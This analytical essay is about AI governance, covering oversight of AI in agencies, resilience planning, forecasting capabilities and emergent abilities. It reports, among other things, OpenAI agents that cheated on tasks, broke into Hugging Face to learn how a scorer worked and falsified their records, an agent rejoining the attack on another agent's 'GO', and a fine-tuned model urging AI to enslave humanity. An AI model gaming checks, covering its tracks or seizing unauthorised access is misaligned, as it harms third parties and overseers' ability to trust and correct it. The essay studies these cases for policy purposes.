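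The pension calculation is easy to govern because an auditor can redo it and get the right answer. For a disability claim, the agency can check that the AI requested the medical records and applied the rules, but it may never learn whether a rejected claimant could have held a job. Wilson noticed that managers in this position tend to supervise procedure because it is all they can see, and that staff then follow it whether or not it achieves anything.

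AI changes the table somewhat. Nobody can follow a police officer all day, but a computer can record every word of an AI's conversation with a claimant. This makes the AI's work easier to observe than a human adviser's, although somebody still has to read the record. The record doesn't show whether the advice helped, so an agency that moves such work to AI may know no more about its results than before. That is a reason to follow up with a sample of claimants a year later.

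### What keeps officials in check

These methods work on people partly because people have something to lose. An official who takes bribes knows he may go to prison. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that overseers of AI don't need access to a system's motives. They would publish prohibitions, detect violations, impose consequences and keep a log that nobody can alter. If the expected loss from breaking the rules exceeds the gain, a strategically competent system should comply, whatever its internal goals. This is the p × L > g condition again, and it assumes that an AI responds to expected consequences roughly as an ambitious official would.

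The break-in at Hugging Face gives a little evidence on this, and it is discouraging. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the OpenAI agents had cheated to get their answers and assumed that a scorer would examine how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked and to falsify their records. No such scorer existed. The prospect of inspection did affect the agents' behavior, but it led them to hide the cheating, much as Chinese officials responded to growth targets by inflating the figures.

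Leaving enforcement to AI systems themselves may not solve this. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents whose characters change at random over time. Populations that began with agents that enforced good behaviour on one another behaved well for longer, but this eventually collapsed too. The model is highly simplified and leaves out people, who could intervene in a real economy. The companies that build and use AI also have money and managers, so courts can punish them as they already punish companies that pollute rivers.

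Bureaucracies are also governable because their staff expose waste, leak documents and refuse unlawful orders. In the Knight essay's example, US Navy officers can recognise an overpriced Air Force project because the Navy flies aircraft too, and they have a strong incentive to tell their friends in Congress because the two services compete for the same budget. A government that replaced thousands of officials with copies of one model would lose thousands of possible witnesses. The main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. Such obedience would solve the principal-agent problem for whoever gave the orders, but make it worse for a public trying to restrain them.

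Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, propose restoring rivalry by having different branches of government, and private companies, run AI systems with different values that check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. All three work in a research team at Google, which would presumably sell some of these systems. Their proposal depends on the auditing system differing enough from the one it audits, since two similar models may make the same mistake.

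Danzig himself raises the objection about time. Market economies took shape in Europe between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, amid great upheaval, and armed forces have spent generations working out how to supervise soldiers. AI is spreading far faster, but people still take as long as ever to reach the agreement that regulation requires. He complains that governments and companies spend far more on the technology than on training its users, and far less still on training its regulators. He would shift some of the money to auditors, lawyers and inspectors.

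Reform after a crisis would also not help with the unrecoverable failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Danzig sets superintelligence aside as speculative and says only that, like markets and bureaucracies, it would be powerless without information about the world. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2022, because companies now routinely give AI agents access to the internet.

### Whether the agents of 2026 have goals of their own

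Farrell and colleagues compared large models with markets, and also denied that such models are intelligent agents or would become agents with more data and computing power. They used "intelligent agent" to mean something that acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They accepted that someone might build such a system one day. The Knight essay, published in May 2026, still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

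That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the episode as the rise and fall of agent "civilisations". The break-in is stronger evidence of independence than activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because OpenAI and outside investigators examined the agents' records. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 points out that on Moltbook one person can register many agents, and people can pose as agents when they post.

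Shalizi and Farrell replied in October 2026 with *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They accept that AI agents can break into computers and prove theorems, and they say such agents are therefore far more than "stochastic parrots", a common term for systems that merely repeat patterns of words. But they attribute the agents' behaviour to role play. A model trained on human writing has absorbed its stock characters and plots, and it continues whichever story it seems to be in. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) describes how the "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent, returns the result of each action to the model, which adds it to the story and continues. Farrell calls using such systems chancy at present.

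One detail of the break-in fits this explanation well. Shalizi and Farrell describe an agent that had apparently stopped after recognising what it was taking part in. It rejoined the attack after seeing a message from another agent that said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Social Europe's article also denies that these systems have real agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents cheated to complete impossible tasks instead of refusing them, so the article regards them as obedient instruments and holds the people who set their goals responsible. But it also reports that a minority refused to take part in the attack on the grounds that it was "unethical". By the article's test, these refusals look like agency, unless they only reflected rules that OpenAI had trained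 into the agents.

Supporters of this view have started to diverge. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, now describes a future society of billions of interacting minds, "human and non-human alike", in which AI agents could fill roles the way people serve as judges and attorneys. He still wants institutions to govern AI, but no longer because he sees it as only a way of using other people's information.

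Whether an AI system's goals are its own matters less to a regulator than whether anyone can foresee and stop what it does to pursue them. The Hugging Face agents served a goal that people had given them and still attacked another company. Denying that AI has agency does help with assigning blame, because a company can't excuse itself by saying that its AI made the decision. But if Shalizi and Farrell are right about role play, that weakens Danzig's proposal, because one line in an applicant's letter might change a model's character, while it is unlikely to change that of a clerk who has handled claims honestly for a year. The benefits agency would then need to rely on firm limits as well as the AI's good record, such as software that stops the AI from making any large payment until a person approves it.

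## The view that society should prepare to absorb failures

A payment limit at a benefits agency caps what each of the AI's mistakes can cost, though it doesn't make them rarer. Some researchers want to protect society in a similar way. They expect AI systems to keep surprising people, so they ask whether a hospital could treat patients while its computers were down, or whether a city could restart its power grid after an attack. Bengio and colleagues call this "resilience", which they define as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. They describe current efforts to build it as uneven and largely untested.

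*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls resilience a necessary part of managing AI's risks over the long term. People who hold this view rarely want to abandon prevention, but they disagree with the other groups about how much it can achieve and about its drawbacks.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people kept control of them.

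Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. An AI that knows everything about banking has no power over anyone's savings until somebody connects it to an account. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, so they want to limit the power that capable systems acquire. An organisation can give an AI only the access it needs for a task, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install software that halts it when it crosses a set limit. As with Leveson's method, nobody has to predict the model's capabilities.

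They also think organisations will have time to take these precautions, because someone has to turn a new AI method into a product and then people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good clue to sepsis but useless as an early warning.

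Some events of 2026 count against this account. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to demand reliable performance in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones, mainly because badly controlled AI would be bad for business. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) cites reports of agents deleting companies' code and leaking sensitive information, and a survey of firms already using AI in which only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better-controlled firms will win in the end, as they believe cautious self-driving car companies did. But a good deal of damage could happen before then, which is why they also want society to prepare for it.

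### Policies for more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI proved wrong. The table applies this test to three kinds of policy they discuss.

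| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government | Helps people find and repair faults | Still helps, by giving earlier warning |
| Open-weight models and more competition | Gives defenders better tools and makes society less dependent on a few companies | Makes a dangerous system harder to contain |
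| Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers | Concentrates power, and exposes many users to the same flaw | Makes dangerous work easier to watch |

They recommend the first kind of policy without reservation and generally reject restrictions. They cautiously support open models and want governments to be ready to change course. Their position on open models is the weakest part of the plan, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released.

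In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought that dangers unknown even to developers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some models. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They demand a stronger justification the more of these features an intervention has.

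They doubt that such restrictions would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They prefer the way people dealt with earlier hacking tools. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws far faster than any person could by feeding software unusual inputs. Criminals could freely get fuzzers, but software makers used them too, and could test their own products more thoroughly than an outsider could. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker has used AI.

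Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that slow adoption may protect workers from sudden unemployment but doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new model without reorganising a company first. The case for resilience against misuse therefore depends on how fast defenders move, and they admit that governments have been poor at moving quickly. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, whereas protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

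### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe where defenders can intervene. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking the capability's existence and spread as given. Climate policy similarly separates cutting emissions from building flood defences. They expect controlling AI capabilities at the source to become harder as training costs fall. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

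One of their examples is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. He sends them to employees of an arms manufacturer, and one of them gives away a password. He then copies secret designs for a weapon and sells them to a foreign government, which builds it.

Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make prosecution a credible threat. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise such messages, install software that flags them, and require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedies reduce the damage after a successful theft. The manufacturer might have stored false designs among the real ones, and the government might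 discourage engineers from working for the buyer if they know what the documents leave out.

Several partial measures can together prevent most of the damage. Suppose avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops four-fifths of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from each theft. Expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or a twentieth of its former level. But if AI then lets criminals send 20 times as many equally convincing messages, expected damage returns to that level. Adaptation has to keep pace with the threat, so Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out, measure the results and begin again. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience".

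The framework is less convincing for some threats, such as a society that has handed too many important decisions to AI. One of the remedies Bernardi and colleagues propose for this is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, which assumes the agencies would still be able to do so.

### Why preparation is underfunded

Frontier developers' safety policies focus on preventing a disaster, with little detail on who would do what if prevention failed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes this to a collective-action problem, in which each organisation acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

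Suppose ten companies depend on the same networks, and each could spend £3 million on emergency staff and drills that would save every one of the ten £1 million. If all ten did, each would spend £3 million and save £10 million. But a company's own £3 million saves it only £1 million, and it benefits from the others' spending whether or not it contributes, so none of them prepares. Uncertainty can make this worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute to avert a catastrophe.

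He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish descriptions of possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. One scenario might be a model that has copied itself onto a cloud company's servers but can't improve itself. The developer might plan to have the servers shut down within minutes, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order. Someone comparing the two plans could find the conflict before an emergency happened.

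Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha acknowledges that some might still file impressive plans that they had no ability or intention to carry out. The registry also depends on people thinking of the right scenarios. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always to a particular threat. Some preparations, such as backup power and emergency contact lists, are useful in emergencies that nobody imagined, but cyberattack drills don't help develop the vaccine needed in a pandemic.

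Jackson gives companies and countries a more selfish reason to prepare. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 60 to accidents and misuse, while another starts two years later, gains as much each year, and loses only 20. The first nets 40 a year and the second 80, so the second catches up at the end of the fourth year. This gives a country good reason to protect itself, but it gives anyone little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

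### Many centres of decision

Research on complex systems offers another reason not to rely on a single plan. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) follows Herbert Simon in defining a complex system as one whose overall behaviour is hard to work out even for someone who knows its parts and the laws they follow. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues advise policymakers to look for feedback loops in such systems. If one company drops a safety check and wins customers, its rivals may drop theirs, amplifying the change. Other loops are corrective, as when insurers raise a company's premiums after each accident, giving it a reason to become more careful. LaForge and colleagues worry that fewer corrective loops will develop if a few organisations control AI research.

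The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage without a single controller. In the 1940s, cities, water companies and industrial firms near Los Angeles were pumping so much groundwater from the West Basin that seawater was seeping in. Each user had a reason to keep pumping while the others did. The users formed an association, negotiated cuts under a court's supervision, and voted for a public district that charged them for pumping and used the money to replenish the basin. A court-appointed watermaster reported how much each user had taken. Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric because several bodies made decisions somewhat independently. These bodies could use local knowledge, and could try a rule and revise it without waiting for one authority to redesign everything.

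*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI and adds the political scientist James C. Scott's argument that central plans fail when they suppress practical local knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American self-driving cars, which federal, state and local authorities all oversee, as a success of polycentric governance. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Officials could suspend Cruise without halting the technology, since its rival Waymo kept operating.

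Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, goes further in *How Power Works*. He claims that no top-down authority can control a complex system, and proposes "immunising" society by replacing central authority with self-governing, highly connected communities. He calls this only a hypothesis. Ostrom's own case suggests he overstates his claim, because the water users needed a court to make their agreement binding. A less sweeping conclusion is that central authorities work better when they support local decisions and learn from them.

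The comparison between AI and a groundwater basin is also open to doubt. The water users suffered from their own overpumping, knew who the others were and could measure what each one took. An AI developer can release a model in one country that causes most of its harm in another, and a lenient regulator anywhere can undo the work of strict ones elsewhere. LaForge and colleagues therefore want some authority that crosses borders, as well as many local centres. The West Basin settlement also took 16 years, from the first lawsuit in 1945 to the final judgment in 1961.

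### The Morris worm and the first emergency response team

The internet's first major security emergency shows how well people can improvise and how long they take to build something permanent. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently wanted to find out how large the network was. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris had it ignore a "yes" one time in seven in case administrators faked the answer. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them.

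*Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, put the number of computers infected by the 1988 internet worm at up to 6,000, roughly a tenth of the internet. University experts analyzed the worm overnight and removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but the auditors warned that a few changes to the code could have made it far more destructive. They also found that nobody was responsible for coordinating the response, so people had trouble warning one another and distributing repairs. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which cut them off from repairs sent over it.

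The Pentagon's research agency then funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), later testimony suggested that the team existed within 72 hours of the worm, but the official announcement came five weeks after it. The team began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. William Scherlis, one of the founders, told *Communications of the ACM* that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they would not publish. The founders expected other teams to follow, and in 1990 an international forum began to connect such teams.

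Trust was a bigger difficulty than technology. Slayton and Clarke's *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020) describes a small group of responders who knew one another personally and struggled when the internet filled with companies and foreign teams they did not know. They had to develop training, accreditation and ways of exchanging data. In May 2000, more than 11 years after the worm, the ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by email. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) found that the federal government had failed to detect the virus early and warn its own agencies, most of which were then affected. Slayton and Clarke's history ends in the early 2000s, when the system had somewhat stabilised but was still a patchwork of global and regional parts.

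The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published its essay on 17 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It recommends treating such incidents as a "gift" when people can understand them and the damage is limited, because they reveal weaknesses before a malicious attacker exploits them. The foundation calls for building response teams for AI agents now, and warns that society does not have most of two decades to do it this time.

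The comparison supports the call for urgency more than the optimism. As the auditors noticed, the worm did limited damage partly because of luck. Nobody could miss the lesson, yet it had not led to a reliable warning system by 2000.

### Failures too large or too fast to absorb

Resilience works only if someone is left to recover, so it does not address the irreversible loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Most of its advocates do not claim that it does. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for threats to humanity's existence. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI itself, and warn that some damage could become permanent if it continues even briefly.

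Narayanan and Kapoor go further in resisting the objection. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, as speculative, because the risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They add that secure networks and well-guarded laboratories would obstruct both a hostile AI and a human criminal. This argument is persuasive for an AI that needs to steal passwords or order DNA, but less so for one that can get around any defence people build. Someone who thinks such a system is likely will see little point in preparing for it.

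Time is a problem even with much weaker systems. If open models match the best closed ones within months, defenders have only those months to prepare, and the WannaCry attack of May 2017 suggests that this may not be enough. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, and the National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

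Defenders can answer that AI will speed up their work too, by finding flaws and writing the repairs. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages so that defenders get them first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But the hospitals of 2017 already had the repair and lacked the staff, money and replacement equipment to install it without interrupting treatment, which a better model does not supply by itself.

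### Who pays

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. A school that has to replace its computers because a new model has made break-ins easier might consider this a disadvantage. The school did not build the model or profit from it, and nobody asked whether it accepted the risk. Jackson's calculation of net benefits does not address this problem, since a country can benefit overall while some of its people gain and others lose.

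Resilience can be paid for in other ways. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes for the victims of cyberattacks. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* argues that companies add to society's exposure by spreading their products widely, which is a reason to charge the largest ones most. The United States built up an oil-spill fund by taxing each barrel a few cents, and the fund can pay for a clean-up before anyone has settled who was to blame. A similar tax on AI could pay to rebuild the school's network, but it would not give the school any say in whether the company released the model.

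## How far new capabilities can be foreseen

Judging by the evidence since 2022, researchers can forecast general progress in AI fairly well, particular skills less well, and changes in how a model tends to behave hardly at all. This matters because institutions need time to prepare. A school, for example, can replace its vulnerable computers in time only if somebody warns it that a model able to break into them is coming. If developers could forecast each new ability a year ahead, much of the case against these institutions would disappear. If nobody can foresee anything, rules that wait for signs of danger will usually come too late.

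### Smooth averages and sudden skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the puzzle of predicting what large models will be able to do. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next word. As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers set during training), loss follows a smooth curve called a scaling law. Engineers can fit this curve to small models and use it to estimate a large model's loss before they train it.

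Particular skills did not follow such a curve. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. Sums make up a tiny share of all text, so a model can get much better at them with little effect on its average loss.

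Companies can invest in a larger model with some confidence, because a lower loss usually means a more useful model, but nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. That matters for governing AI, as does the fact that some skills stay hidden until a user happens to ask for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject.

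*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. One example shows how experts can misread a model's failure. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was to blame. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of similar design, so the skill had required only a larger model.

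### Ten steps that must all be right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and has an independent probability p of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
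|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy at each step rises by about a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while success at the whole task rises more than eightfold. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see an ability appear with little warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same effect from a scaling law. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per symbol, where c is positive and α is negative, its chance of getting one symbol right is exp(−(N/c)^α). Its chance of getting all L symbols of an answer right is roughly that number to the power L. As N grows, the loss falls smoothly, but the chance of getting a long answer right stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

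"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Scores jumped suddenly as models grew when only perfect answers earned a mark, but improved steadily when the wrong digits in each answer were counted. On a test with many more questions, small models that had seemed to have no ability got a few right. A short test easily misses such low success rates. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step task about 6 times in 1,000, so it has a 55 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

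More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two marking schemes. One gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. The other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest, so a tiny change in its ratings could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were illusions, not that such abilities are impossible. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved while the models still scored near chance, but they could not use this to predict how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

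A regulator may be surprised even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right. An attacker who gets only nine of the ten steps of a break-in right steals nothing, so a regulator who wants to prevent theft has good reason to care about the all-or-nothing score. She can get earlier warning by measuring accuracy at each step, provided she knows what the steps are. But small errors in her forecast of that accuracy compound over many steps. If she expects 95 per cent accuracy at each step and the true figure is between 93 and 97, the success rate could be from 48 to 74 per cent for ten steps, and from 11 to 40 per cent for thirty.

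The calculation also assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, but an agent may notice a failed step and try again. With one independent second try at each step, 80 per cent accuracy becomes 96 per cent, and success at the whole task rises from 11 to 66 per cent. Better software around a model could cause that jump without any retraining. Step-by-step prompting had a similar effect on sums with large numbers, according to Bengio and colleagues. They report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and that it is not yet clear whether new forecasting methods will help.

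### Forecasts from smaller models and early training

Developers want to predict how well a large model will do at a task from the results of smaller models. In 2023, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39 per cent. Performance on each of the other 28 jumped, declined, rose and then fell, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

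The details of an experiment could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, models improved irregularly in one research group's data and along a clean trend in another's. The groups used different model designs and gave the models different numbers of answer choices. A regulator therefore can't assume that a trend from one company's tests will hold for another company's models.

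Some of the irregularity comes from poorly tuned experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Even then, small errors accumulated as they extrapolated, and GPT-3 was already about 650 times larger than their largest model. Their method predicts loss, not ability. To infer ability from loss, they rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal. Rival companies train on different data, most of it secret, so outsiders can't use loss in this way to compare their models.

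In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how other models' accuracy would change during training. Given the first fifth of a training run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual curve-fitting method had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the actual loss from later in the run. The curve-fitting method's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

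An average error of 2 points across 66 tasks is impressive, but it can hide a large error on one task, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters. The network was also less reliable at choosing between training plans. When Hu and colleagues had it predict which of two models would perform better at the end of training, it was right 76.6 per cent of the time.

Researchers can also get early warning by looking for partial understanding. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions to hard problems and recorded the probability each model gave to each next word. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still give the crucial step a high probability when it reaches that point in a worked solution. The researchers used these probabilities to rank 18 models on six demanding benchmarks in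 science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual results, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary text. In a separate experiment, they forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in computing, with about half the error of other methods.

This could help a laboratory judge whether a model is close to being able to design a pathogen. But somebody would first have to write out a solution, so Yampolskiy's objection about capabilities that nobody tests for still applies.

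Researchers have also looked for warning signs inside a network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models to continue patterns that had appeared earlier in a text. A component that tracks the preceding word always formed before this ability did, by about 15 per cent of the training run. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason. In all ten runs where he had made the ability impossible, the component still formed, giving a false alarm. A rule that also required an early sign in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms in those runs. This is a single researcher's preprint about one simple, well-understood ability, so it shows only that such warnings are possible. Nobody has identified a comparable component for hacking.

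### Surprises in how a model behaves

These methods forecast a model's abilities but not its tendencies, which were the difficulty with OpenAI's sycophantic update. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a more alarming example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and never mentioned them, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

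The flawed code alone did not cause the hostility, which disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned something about the sort of character who would secretly supply bad code. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual ones highly surprising.

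OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied this behaviour, and removed the behaviour with about 120 examples of good code. The fault could be corrected once someone had noticed it, but a developer who tested only the model's coding ability would have had no reason to ask it about enslaving people.

### How the forecasts have turned out

General progress has been the easiest thing to forecast. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it gave the best model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of about 16 points a year. Another Epoch analysis from that month put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so extending that trend would have given a roughly correct forecast. But Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calculates that the best score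 grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

Results in narrower fields have been less regular. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were better at cyberattacks than its own trends had predicted. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best AI score of 0.5 per cent when it released the puzzles in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

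Expert forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

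Other forecasts have expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that agents would solve 85 per cent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025. The best reported scores in August 2025 were just under 75 per cent.

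In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods by using older models' results to predict those of newer models. The best method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. They then used a similar method to forecast that the best agents would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Anthropic had reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat high but within the typical error.

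The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was much less certain. The best guess was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, but the 95 per cent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A government that needs three years to train inspectors can't plan much around a range that wide.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

Forecasts also need to start from a reliable measurement, which tests stop providing as models approach full marks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at just over five. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results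 beyond that.

If a test contains only five tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, a model that completes four and a model that completes all five differ by one result, which could be luck. Yet one of them might handle a project that takes a person a month. A company whose safety policy sets a limit above the test's ceiling can't tell from the test whether a model has crossed it.

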